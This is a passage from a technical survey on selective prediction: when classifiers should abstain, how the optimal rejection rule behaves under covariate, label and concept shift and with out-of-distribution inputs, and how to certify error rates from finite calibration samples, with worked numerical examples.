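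Zhu and colleagues describe modern networks as typically overconfident, which is usually corrected with a fitted temperature above 1. If their networks needed such temperatures, their slightly negative result fits the pattern that Galil and colleagues found. The number of labels may also matter, because temperature scaling has more room to reorder inputs by confidence with ImageNet's 1,000 classes than with CIFAR-10's 10. Label smoothing and mixup tend to lower confidence, so networks trained with them may need a temperature below 1, which would partly reverse the damage to their ranking. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, and a direct test would have to vary the training method, the temperature and the number of labels separately.

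Across the 523 classifiers, those that ranked their answers better tended to have lower calibration error, but the rank correlation was only moderate (−0.44). The correlation was stronger among 33 ResNet networks (−0.74), but it reversed among 28 XCiT networks (+0.76), where those that ranked their answers better tended to be worse calibrated. Calibration error is therefore an unreliable way to choose a model for selective prediction.

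A developer can first choose the model and temperature that rank held-out answers best, then apply an increasing recalibration function so that 1 − c is the right threshold for a reject cost of c. The second step is unnecessary if the user specifies a coverage instead.

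## How the optimal rule changes under distribution shift

Recalibration relies on held-out data that resemble the inputs the system will meet in deployment. This resemblance may be lost after a hospital replaces its scanner or an epidemic starts. Chow's proof depends only on the label probabilities in deployment, so for a fixed reject cost, the best rule is still a threshold on total uncertainty, provided that this uncertainty is calculated for the deployment distribution. A model trained on old data calculates it for the old distribution instead. The size of the difference, and whether it can be corrected, depends on the kind of shift.

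| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | how common each input is | the label probabilities for each input |
| Label shift | how common each class is | what inputs from each class look like |
| Concept shift | the label probabilities for a given input | sometimes the inputs themselves |
| New classes | some inputs belong to no known class | the relation between inputs and labels for the other inputs |

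### Different inputs, same label probabilities

If the label probabilities are known, Chow's rule makes the same decision on each input before and after a covariate shift. Franc and Paplham point out that the optimal rule does not depend on how common the inputs are. Its results do, as this example with c = 0.2 shows:

| Group | Chance of error | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.02 | 60% | 20% |
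| Medium | 0.10 | 30% | 40% |
| Hard | 0.30 | 10% | 40% |

The rule answers the easy and medium inputs and abstains on the hard ones. After the shift, coverage falls from 90% to 60%, selective risk rises from 4.7% to 7.3%, and the average loss doubles from 0.062 to 0.124. No other rule has a lower average loss on the new inputs.

A threshold chosen to meet a risk target needs to change after the shift. With selective risk capped at 5%, the model could previously answer all of the easy and medium groups. After the shift, it can answer the easy group but only 30% of the medium group, and coverage drops to 32%.

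*Shift Happens* (2021) warns that a classifier can also perform worse under covariate shift if it was not optimal to begin with. One example is the earlier model with a constant confidence of 0.8, which was calibrated only because easy inputs (95% accuracy) and hard ones (65%) were equally common. If hard inputs rise to 80% of the total, its accuracy falls to 71% and it becomes overconfident, even though the label probabilities for each input have not changed. At c = 0.25, answering everything then has an average loss of 0.29, worse than abstaining on everything. Any model with grouping loss can lose calibration this way.

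If the training data cover all the new inputs, developers can give each old example a weight of p_new(x) ÷ p_old(x), so that the weighted data match the new distribution. Rabanser and Papernot list this among the remedies for shift, along with statistical tests to detect it. Weighting can't help where there are no old examples. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, call such regions blind spots. Their example is that no dataset collected before 2019 includes lung scans with signs of COVID-19.

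Kalai and Kanade propose a method for a fixed reject cost c that uses unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. It chooses the abstentions that minimise the worst-case loss over all classifiers in a given family that fit the training labels. Suppose that c = 0.2 and that only one other classifier fits the training data, disagreeing with the chosen classifier on 10% of the new inputs. Abstaining on those inputs adds 0.02 to the average loss, while answering them could add 0.10. If there are instead 100 other classifiers, each disagreeing with the chosen one on a different 1% of the inputs, every label is in doubt. But only one classifier can be the true one, so answering everything has an average loss of at most 0.01, compared with 0.20 for abstaining on everything.

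The method assumes that the labels are noise-free and that the true classifier belongs to the family. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that a guarantee against arbitrary shifts requires either structural assumptions like these or the option to abstain.

The best order for rejecting inputs also stays the same under covariate shift. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, rank inputs by the ratio of two densities, one for inputs the model classifies correctly and one for those it gets wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the input's overall density cancels out, so this ratio equals the odds that the answer is right, multiplied by a constant. Heng and Soh prove that softmax response, which ranks inputs by their highest softmax output, gives the best order if that output equals the chance of being right on every input. Otherwise, they estimate the ratio from an input's distances to training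 examples that the model classified correctly and incorrectly. The cancellation helps explain why these distances can still be useful after a shift, but the estimate becomes unreliable where both kinds of example are rare.

### Correcting for new class frequencies

Under label shift, a disease might become more common while its symptoms stay the same. *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance* (Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje, 2018) uses flu season as an example, when the same symptoms are more likely to mean flu.

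By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a label given an input is proportional to p(x | y) times the frequency of the class. Since p(x | y) has not changed, it is enough to replace the old frequency with the new one. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) gives the resulting formula:

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × p_new(y)/p_old(y) ÷ (the sum of these products over all labels)

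Suppose a model was trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and gives a new patient a 90% probability of disease, but only 10% of patients have the disease in deployment. The ratio of deployment frequency to training frequency is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for "disease" and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for "healthy". Multiplying the model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "disease" and 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 for "healthy", so the corrected probability of disease is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.18) = 0.5.

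The table shows the effect on Chow's rule with c = 0.2.

| Model's probability of disease | Decision without correction | Corrected probability | Decision with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | "disease" | 0.92 | "disease" |
| 0.90 | "disease" | 0.50 | abstain |
| 0.50 | abstain | 0.10 | "healthy" |
| 0.10 | "healthy" | 0.01 | "healthy" |

The rule still abstains when the probability of disease is between 0.2 and 0.8, but this range now corresponds to original model outputs between 0.69 and 0.97. The correction also changes how inputs rank by uncertainty. The least certain patient is now the one with an original output of 0.90, rather than 0.50. Resetting a threshold on the original confidence therefore can't replace the correction, even for a user who only requires a certain coverage.

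Usually nobody knows the new class frequencies. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues proposed estimating them from unlabelled inputs. Their algorithm starts from the old frequencies and corrects the model's probabilities on the new inputs. It then averages the corrected probabilities to get a better estimate of the frequencies, and repeats until the estimate settles. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, point out that this needs no retraining but assumes calibrated probabilities, which modern networks usually lack. When they first calibrated the network appropriately, they found the algorithm hard to beat.

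Shrikumar and colleagues applied the same correction before deciding where to abstain. It tended to improve several rejection methods, but not a method that used a separate threshold for each class, tuned on validation data from before the shift. Such thresholds may be wrong once the class frequencies change. Limiting the error rate within each class avoids this problem, and *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proves that such limits still hold after any label shift.

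### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal a new relation

Under concept shift, the label probabilities for a given input change, for example because doctors redefine a disease. The best rule is still to compare total uncertainty with c, but unlabelled inputs don't reveal the new probabilities. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an extreme case in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. The pictures stay the same, so no analysis of them could detect the swap.

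Even milder shifts can be impossible to tell apart. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with normal distributions, but a medical test with two possible results is a simpler example. Suppose half of all patients used to be sick, and the test was positive for 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, so half of all results were positive. Now 68% are positive. This could be covariate shift, where positive results are more common but equally informative, or label shift, where 80% of patients are now sick.

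| Explanation | Probability of disease after a positive result | Probability of disease after a negative result | Best rule at c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.80 | 0.20 | answer for all patients |
| Label shift | 0.94 | 0.50 | abstain after a negative result |

More unlabelled data can't show which explanation is correct, because both predict 68% positive results. Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data can be determined only if assumptions about the shift rule out all but one set of label probabilities.

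They nevertheless obtained useful estimates with a simple method. It finds the confidence threshold at which the share of old inputs below it equals the old error rate, then uses the share of new inputs below that threshold as the estimate of the new error rate. Across a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were at least two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But if the labels for cats and dogs were swapped, the estimate would not change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as the hardest kind of shift and concludes that any solution has to include further learning, possibly from new labelled examples.

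### Inputs from outside the known classes

A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to separate uncertainty about which known label is right from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution.

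Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a mixture of ordinary inputs and outliers. They charge c_in for rejecting an ordinary input, c_out for answering an outlier, and 1 − c_in − c_out for misclassifying an ordinary input. These charges also reflect how common outliers are. If p_in and p_out are the densities of ordinary inputs and outliers, the system should reject when

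(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − max p_in(y | x)) + c_out × p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in

The left side is the expected cost of answering and the right side is the cost of rejecting, both divided by p_in(x). The second term adds a penalty proportional to the density ratio.

Let c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.1, and suppose the classifier has a confidence of 0.99. The first term is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the input is five times as dense among outliers as among ordinary inputs, the second term is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The total of 0.507 exceeds 0.2, so the system should reject the input despite the classifier's confidence. At this confidence, the system should reject any input whose density ratio exceeds about 1.9. With c_out = 0, the density ratio drops out and the rule reduces to Chow's.

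The density ratio may seem to be a separate consideration from total uncertainty, but with a fixed reject cost it is part of it. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive a similar rule with a separate loss for each outcome. Suppose that answering an outlier costs 1, like any other error, and that abstaining costs c on every input. Let r be the expected loss of the answer if the input is ordinary, g the density ratio and π the share of outliers among all inputs. Their rule is then to answer when

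r + (1 − c) × k ≤ c, where k = g × π/(1 − π)

Here k is the odds that the input is an outlier, so the probability of an outlier is k/(1 + k) and the expected loss of answering is (r + k)/(1 + k). Requiring this loss to be at most c and rearranging gives the same inequality. The rule is Chow's rule for the deployment distribution, with "none of the known classes" as an extra label that the classifier cannot predict.

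When 10% of all inputs are outliers, an input with a confidence of 0.99 and a density ratio of 5 has a total uncertainty of 0.36 under the deployment distribution. A classifier trained only on ordinary inputs calculates 0.01, so at c = 0.2 it answers when it should abstain.

The classifier can also put inputs in the wrong order. Narasimhan and colleagues study the open-set setting, in which one class was missing from the training data. The classifier divides all the probability among the known classes. In this example, the missing class is "fox":

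| Picture | True probability of cat, dog, fox | Softmax confidence in "cat" | Actual chance that "cat" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.19, 0.01, 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The softmax values would be exactly right if every picture showed a cat or a dog. But the classifier assigns higher confidence to its answer for picture 2, which probably shows a fox. If the loss function makes it best to reject whenever the probability of the missing class exceeds 0.5, the system should reject picture 2 and classify picture 1.

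Narasimhan and colleagues show that this rule is equivalent to rejecting inputs whose softmax confidence is above a threshold, the opposite of softmax response. The threshold varies from input to input. Here it is twice the true probability of the most likely known class, so it is 0.38 for picture 2 and 1.10 for picture 1, which is unreachable because confidence cannot exceed 1. Reversing softmax response would therefore not work in general. Sometimes no constant threshold is useful, because if the known classes are equally likely on every input, softmax confidence stays the same even when the probability of the missing class changes.

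### Learning the density ratio

Ordinary training data alone aren't enough to estimate the density ratio. Pictures of cats and dogs, for example, don't show whether the outliers will look like aeroplanes or foxes. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that no algorithm with only ordinary data can come arbitrarily close to the best rule for every possible distribution, however many examples it has. An algorithm can avoid this limit only by using other data or making assumptions about the distributions.

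In their version of the problem, the system must answer at least a share t of the ordinary inputs. The quantity to minimize is (1 − α) times the selective risk on ordinary inputs, plus α times the share of outliers that the system answers. The best rule again puts a threshold on a weighted sum:

r(x) + (α × t ÷ (1 − α)) × g(x)

With α = 0.5 and t = 0.9, the density ratio has a weight of 0.9. The rule doesn't depend on how common outliers are in deployment, which is convenient because users rarely know that frequency.

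An unlabelled sample of inputs from deployment, with ordinary inputs and outliers mixed together, can supply the missing information. Franc and colleagues train a second classifier to distinguish this sample from known ordinary inputs. Its output gives m(x), the density of an input in the deployment sample divided by its density among ordinary inputs. If a share π of the sample consists of outliers, m = πg + (1 − π), and therefore

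g(x) = (m(x) − (1 − π)) ÷ π

With π = 0.1, an input that is 1.5 times as dense in the deployment sample as among ordinary inputs has a density ratio of 6. If the developer wrongly sets π to 0.2, the ratio becomes 3.5. The method therefore has to estimate π as well, which is possible only if the outlier distribution is not itself a mixture containing the ordinary one. Otherwise, a small share of pure outliers would produce the same sample as a larger share of outliers drawn from such a mixture. The second classifier also needs a suitable form. The form that Franc and colleagues use is exact if the features of ordinary inputs and outliers follow normal distributions with the same covariance.

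In a test with ImageNet as the ordinary data and SSB-Hard, a difficult set, as the outliers, the area under the combined risk curve was 17.5% for softmax response, 14.3% for the estimated density ratio alone and 6.4% for the weighted sum. These results depend on having the right outliers in the deployment sample, which came from the same collection as the test images.

Narasimhan and colleagues also tested what happens when the outliers used in training come from a different source than the test outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, training on an unlabelled mixture often gave the best results when the two sources matched. When they didn't, versions of the rule that used only ordinary data often did better. Those versions replace the density ratio with a score calculated from the network's internal features, and their performance depends heavily on which score is used. With ImageNet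 as the ordinary data and pictures of celebrities as outliers, one score reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.241 for softmax response to 0.145, while another increased it to 0.337.

### Does extra weight on epistemic uncertainty help?

Total uncertainty already includes epistemic uncertainty, which should be high on unfamiliar inputs. If the learner's beliefs are right for the deployment distribution, giving epistemic uncertainty more weight to handle shift double-counts it. Input B in the earlier example had a total uncertainty of 0.3, all of it epistemic. At a reject cost of 0.4, the system should answer, but the sum of total and epistemic uncertainty is 0.6, so a threshold on that sum would make it abstain.

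When the beliefs are wrong, the extra weight on epistemic uncertainty may have no effect. Suppose that every network in an ensemble learned from equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and gives a patient a 90% probability of disease. The networks agree, so their epistemic uncertainty is zero. If the disease then falls to 10% of cases, the expected loss rises to 0.5, but adding epistemic uncertainty leaves the score at 0.1. In the fox example, well-trained networks may all give picture 2 a confidence near 0.95 because that value is correct for the distribution they learned from, so training on more pictures of cats and dogs would not fix the error.

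Giving epistemic uncertainty extra weight is more useful on unfamiliar inputs where networks disagree less than they should. If their epistemic uncertainty is half what it should be on those inputs, doubling it would correct the total there, but it would also make the total too high on familiar inputs where the original estimate was right. The best weight therefore depends on the shift, and a developer would need labelled examples from the new distribution to check it.

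Experiments show that epistemic uncertainty can help detect outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, Hofman and colleagues found that the log-loss version was the most reliable, though this can depend on the shift. The zero-one version gave a weaker signal because it is zero whenever the networks agree on the label. In the *probly* benchmark on ImageNet, they found that an ensemble clearly beat a single network at detecting outliers, but not at selective prediction. Evidential models were among the worst detectors. According to *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), the best detectors often don't use the disagreement measures from the standard decompositions.

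A score that detects outliers better can be worse for deciding when to abstain. Xia and Bouganis (2022) point out in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* that a selective predictor should reject both outliers and the ordinary inputs it would misclassify, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the two. In one of their tests, a score calculated from the network's raw outputs detected outliers better than softmax confidence did. It did so by giving misclassified ordinary inputs scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. This helps a detector that must accept all ordinary inputs, but makes it harder for a selective predictor to reject the misclassified ones.

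## Guaranteeing an error rate from a finite sample

A user who caps selective risk at 5% needs a threshold that meets the cap in deployment. Nobody knows the true error rate at any threshold, so developers estimate it from a calibration sample, a set of labelled examples that the model did not see in training. The estimate can fall below the cap even when the true rate is above it. For example, a threshold with a true error rate of 6% would produce 4 or fewer errors among 100 answered examples about 28% of the time.

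A finite-sample guarantee allows for this kind of luck. It has the form

with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, selective risk ≤ r*

where the user chooses both the target r* and the failure probability δ. If 1,000 developers each drew their own calibration sample and used δ = 0.001, on average at most one of them would choose a threshold that exceeds the target. The confidence scores do not have to be calibrated, and the model does not have to be good.

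### Bounding the error at each threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm for finding such a threshold for a trained network:

1. Rank the calibration examples by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the middle of the ranking, and count the answers and errors above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk from these two counts.
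4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more inputs. Otherwise, raise it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, halving the remaining range each time.

With 1,000 calibration examples, the search takes ten steps.

The bound in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. If the classifier makes k errors on n answered examples, the bound is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would have probability δ:

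Σ from j = 0 to k of C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. If the true error rate were above b, the probability of seeing so few errors would be below δ. When there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For example, if the threshold is a single one chosen in advance, 1,000 answered examples with no errors and δ = 0.001 give b = 1 − 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.7%.

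| Answered examples | Errors | Observed error rate | Bound at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1.3% |

Each bound can fail with probability δ, so trying ten thresholds could raise the total failure probability to 10δ. The algorithm therefore uses δ/10 for each. For 1,000 answered examples without errors, this raises the bound from 0.69% to 0.92%. Testing all 1,000 possible thresholds would require δ/1,000 for each, so the algorithm searches by halving instead. The published proof treats each threshold as fixed, but the search uses labels from earlier steps to choose the next one. Later methods avoid this problem by listing the candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels.

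In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 25,000 labelled ImageNet images and δ = 0.001 to guarantee a top-5 error rate of at most 2% for a ResNet-50 network that answered 59% of the test images. A top-5 answer is right if the true label is among the network's five most probable ones. When only the most probable label counted, coverage under the same guarantee was 26%. The observed error rates on the test images were 1.9% in the first case and 1.6% in the second. The networks are now out of date, but the same calculation works for any newer model.

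### Zero error when labels have no noise

A learner can guarantee zero error under much stronger assumptions. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, assume that the input fully determines the label and that the true rule belongs to a known class of hypotheses. Their learner keeps every hypothesis that classifies all the training examples correctly, and it predicts a label for an input only if all these hypotheses agree on that label. The prediction is always correct because the true rule is one of the hypotheses kept.

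Suppose inputs are numbers and the label is positive above some unknown cutoff. If the largest negative example is 3.1 and the smallest positive one is 3.4, the cutoff can be anywhere in between. The learner abstains between 3.1 and 3.4 and answers everywhere else.

No other strategy that guarantees zero error can answer on more inputs. If two consistent hypotheses disagree about an input, either could be the true rule, so any answer might be wrong.

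Without label noise, knowing the true labeling rule would make the label certain, so aleatoric uncertainty is zero and total uncertainty equals epistemic uncertainty. For a finite hypothesis class, El-Yaniv and Wiener's rejection rule corresponds to answering only where total uncertainty is zero, provided that the learner gives every consistent hypothesis some weight. They point out that the rule does not come from thresholding a classifier's soft scores, which is the usual practice.

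The cost of zero error is lost coverage. For a class of F hypotheses and m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (F × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ m

With 100 hypotheses and δ = 0.001, coverage is at least 92.4% after 1,000 examples and 99.2% after 10,000. With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage may be zero. In the researchers' example, the classifier separates two classes with a straight line, and the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. A line that fits all the training examples can separate a new point from its neighbours on the same arc, so the learner abstains on every new input, however many examples it has seen. This outcome depends on the unusual distribution of inputs. If the inputs come from a mixture of normal distributions, the researchers can guarantee some coverage, and the guarantee improves with more data.

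*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) reports a general condition for avoiding this kind of failure: the share of abstentions shrinks towards zero for every distribution exactly when the class has a finite "star number". This is the size of the largest set of points on which some hypothesis can have its label changed at any single point and still match a hypothesis in the class. The star number is 2 for cutoffs on a line and infinite for straight boundaries in the plane.

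Learners can't promise zero error when labels contain noise, as real labels usually do. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) instead aim to match the best hypothesis in the class on the inputs the learner answers. Under a condition on the noise, the region where their learner abstains shrinks as the training set grows. But the exact method requires finding the hypothesis with the fewest training errors, which can take too much computation, so they use an approximation in practice.

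### Why conformal risk control does not cover selective risk

Conformal risk control offers a simpler guarantee than the binomial method. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a loss with a maximum of B that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Their method chooses the most lenient threshold at which

(sum of the n calibration losses + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

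The extra B allows for the worst possible loss on the next input. If calibration and deployment inputs come from the same source, the expected loss on that input is at most α. This expectation also averages over calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can still lead to a threshold with an expected loss above α.

The method can limit the share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer, because a stricter threshold never adds wrong answers. With 999 calibration examples and α = 5%, it allows at most 49 errors. But selective risk is the share of given answers that are wrong, and that share can rise as the threshold becomes stricter, as it did for the ten images in the opening example.

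*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) expresses the cap on selective risk as a cap on an average loss. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and α for an abstention. Selective risk is at most α exactly when the average loss is at most α. Chow's rule uses the same loss when the loss for a rejection is set to α. Abstaining on everything gives an average loss of α, so the cap requires the system to do at least that well.

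When a stricter threshold rejects an input, the loss on that input falls from 1 to α if the answer was wrong but rises from 0 to α if it was right. Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The 2022 paper proves that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its upper bound, B.

The paper also gives a fix, which replaces each loss with its highest value at the current threshold or any stricter one. This is useless for selective risk because every correct answer then has a loss of α, so the average can't fall below α. After the correction for the next input, the average is always above α, and the method abstains on everything. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this fix with one that adjusts only the average loss, which is less conservative but has no finite-sample guarantee.

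Angelopoulos instead measures how much the chosen threshold depends on any single calibration example. If removing one example moves the threshold past only a few others in the ranking, the expected loss can exceed α only slightly. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, he estimated this excess at 0.006 by resampling the calibration data. Accuracy on the answered images was just under 90% without a correction and just above 90% when α was lowered by 0.006. He leaves a proof of the estimate's reliability to future work.

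### Testing thresholds one by one

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a high-probability guarantee for selective risk without requiring the risk to fall steadily as the threshold gets stricter. For each candidate threshold, it tests the null hypothesis that the selective risk exceeds α. The p-value is the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed if the true rate were exactly α, and the method accepts the threshold as safe if this p-value is small enough.

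In the following example, α is 5% and δ is 0.1:

| Threshold | Answered | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.026 |
| Medium | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 0.036 |
| Lenient | 600 | 25 | 4.2% | 0.20 |

The simplest way to allow for three tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by three and requires a p-value of at most 0.033. Only the strictest threshold passes. Fixed-sequence testing uses the full δ for every test, but the developer must decide the order in advance and stop at the first failure. If the developer starts with the strictest threshold, the first two pass and the third fails, so the system can answer twice as many inputs as with the Bonferroni correction.

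Each threshold can be tested at the full level δ because certifying any unsafe threshold requires passing the test at the first unsafe one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. This guarantee holds however risk changes between thresholds. But if risk is high at a strict threshold and lower at a more lenient one, the procedure may stop too early and lose coverage. Starting the sequence at several points reduces this loss but requires dividing δ among them.

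The same procedure can cap the squared error in regression, or several risks at once. In the ImageNet test by Angelopoulos, the model made predictions for fewer images under Learn then Test with δ = 0.1 than under either version of conformal risk control. This is expected because the Learn then Test guarantee must hold for at least 90% of calibration samples, rather than on average over all of them.

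### What a certified error rate leaves out

A cap on selective risk applies to the answered inputs as a whole. Suppose that 90% of the answers concern one group of patients and have an error rate of 2%, while the other 10% concern a second group and have an error rate of 32%. The overall error rate is 5%. A separate guarantee for the second group would require enough labelled examples from that group, and even 100 error-free answers would only give an upper bound of 6.7% at δ = 0.001. An overall error rate also combines different kinds of error. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* controls the two error types separately among the answered cases. None of these guarantees gives the probability that an individual answer is wrong.

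The guarantee holds even if the score ranks errors badly, but coverage is lower. If the error rate is capped at 10%, the earlier model with a constant confidence of 0.8 must abstain on every input. With a score that separated easy inputs from hard ones, it could answer half of all inputs.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured this effect with a network that was 92.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. It compared five scores and split a total failure probability of 5% equally across 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. Certifying an error rate of 5% then takes at least 171 answered examples without a single error. With only 250 calibration images, a score must therefore place very few errors near the top of its ranking for a threshold to be certified. No threshold was certified for two of the scores: the distance between an image's internal features and the average features of its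 predicted class, and a combination of that distance with softmax confidence and entropy.

With 1,000 calibration images, the network answered 84.8% of the test images using entropy alone and 80.6% using the three-part combination. The observed error rates were 2.1% and 2.2%, far below the 5% target, because the bound must allow for chance and the large number of combinations. The study used one network and one training run, so the ranking of the scores may not carry over to other models.

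The most fragile assumption is that calibration and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. In the earlier covariate shift example, selective risk rose from 4.7% to 7.3% when hard inputs became more common. A 5% bound on selective risk that was correct for the old inputs would have failed on the new ones, however many old inputs were in the calibration sample.

### Reweighting the calibration sample

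A guarantee can still hold under covariate shift if the developer knows each input's weight, which is its new density divided by its old density. In the earlier example, the shares of easy, medium and hard inputs changed from 60%, 30% and 10% to 20%, 40% and 40%, so the weights are 1/3, 4/3 and 4.

One exact method keeps each calibration example with probability proportional to its weight and discards the rest. From 1,000 examples, it keeps on average 50 of the 600 easy ones, 100 of the 300 medium ones and all 100 hard ones. These 250 examples have the new proportions, so the binomial bound applies to them unchanged. But if the system answers only easy and medium inputs, the bound is computed from about 150 answered examples instead of 900. The bound is therefore looser, which may require a stricter threshold, and there is no general limit on how much coverage this loses.

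The method assumes that the label probabilities for each input are unchanged, that the weights are known, and that every kind of new input already appears in the old distribution. The guarantee is no longer exact if the weights are estimated.

### Arbitrary new inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that training and deployment inputs overlap. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, and the deployment inputs may follow any distribution. As in the noise-free theory, the true labelling rule belongs to a known class, and it must stay the same in deployment.

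The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches the hypothesis class for another classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but often disagrees with it on the new inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such classifier is left. Rejectron abstains less than the rule that requires every consistent hypothesis to agree, because it ignores disagreements that affect few of the new inputs.

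Suppose the positive inputs form an interval on a line, but all the training examples are negative. The interval could lie in any one gap between them. If the system abstains in every gap that contains more than five new inputs and answers "negative" elsewhere, it can make at most five errors.

The guarantee limits the sum of two rates:

share of training-type inputs rejected + share of new inputs answered wrongly ≤ ε

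With n labelled and n unlabelled examples, ε is roughly √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. The VC dimension d is the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. Without a shift, ordinary learning achieves roughly d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower √(d/n) rate is unavoidable, so halving ε takes about four times as much data, compared with twice as much without a shift.

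The second rate differs from selective risk because its denominator includes the rejected inputs. If the system answers 10% of new inputs and gives wrong answers to 1% of all new inputs, the selective risk is 10%.

The guarantee limits abstention on the new inputs only indirectly. Their rejection rate is at most the rate on inputs from the training distribution plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. In the example with easy, medium and hard inputs, this distance is 0.4, so the shift could raise the rejection rate by up to 40 percentage points. If the old and new inputs do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the system may abstain on every new input.

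Label noise weakens the result considerably. If even the best classifier in the class has an error rate of η on both distributions, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below the order of √η. In a small test on handwritten letters, the researchers trained on lower-case letters and added capitals to the new inputs. One variant of the algorithm, which chooses its rejections without using labels, rejected mostly capitals. They warn against using the method to make up for unrepresentative training data, because the rejections could fall mostly on the groups missing from the data, for example in a face classifier trained mainly on light-skinned people.

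### Stopping partway through a task

A robot or a driving system makes a sequence of decisions, and one bad action can lead it into situations that its training data never covered. *Learning When to Stop* extends the approach of Goldwasser and colleagues to this setting, which it calls selective imitation learning. In a training environment, the learner sees the situations an expert encounters and the actions the expert takes. In a new environment, it sees only the situations. For instance, dashcam footage from another city shows the road but not the driver's steering commands.

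The method, SeqRejectron, first chooses a policy (a rule for selecting actions) that reproduces the expert's training actions, along with a small set of other policies that fit the same data. The system follows the first policy until one of the others would act differently, then stops. For policies without randomness, the theory guarantees that the system rarely stops in the training environment and that its expected cost in the new environment, up to the point where it stops, is close to the expert's.

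If Rejectron were applied separately at every step, the data it needs would grow with the square of the task's length. SeqRejectron instead compares whole sequences of actions, so its data requirement doesn't grow with length if the total loss over a task stays bounded. The theory assumes that the same expert acts in both environments and that the class of policies includes the expert's, although a weaker version allows some mismatch.

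In the experiments, the expert took over whenever the system stopped. The researchers trained a policy on 30 demonstrations and measured how much of the performance gap between that policy and the expert the combined system closed:

| Task and change in the new environment | Share of gap closed | Training-environment episodes with a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber, harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
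| Freeway, harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders, harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Walking robot, motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Part of each gain comes from the expert's actions after the stop, so the figures measure how well the system timed its stops rather than how well it acted alone. The experiments also used an approximation of the algorithm. In every task except Pendulum, stopping when enough of a larger group of policies disagreed worked about as well as SeqRejectron, and so did choosing the comparison policies at random. Only Pendulum therefore provides evidence for SeqRejectron's particular way of choosing them.

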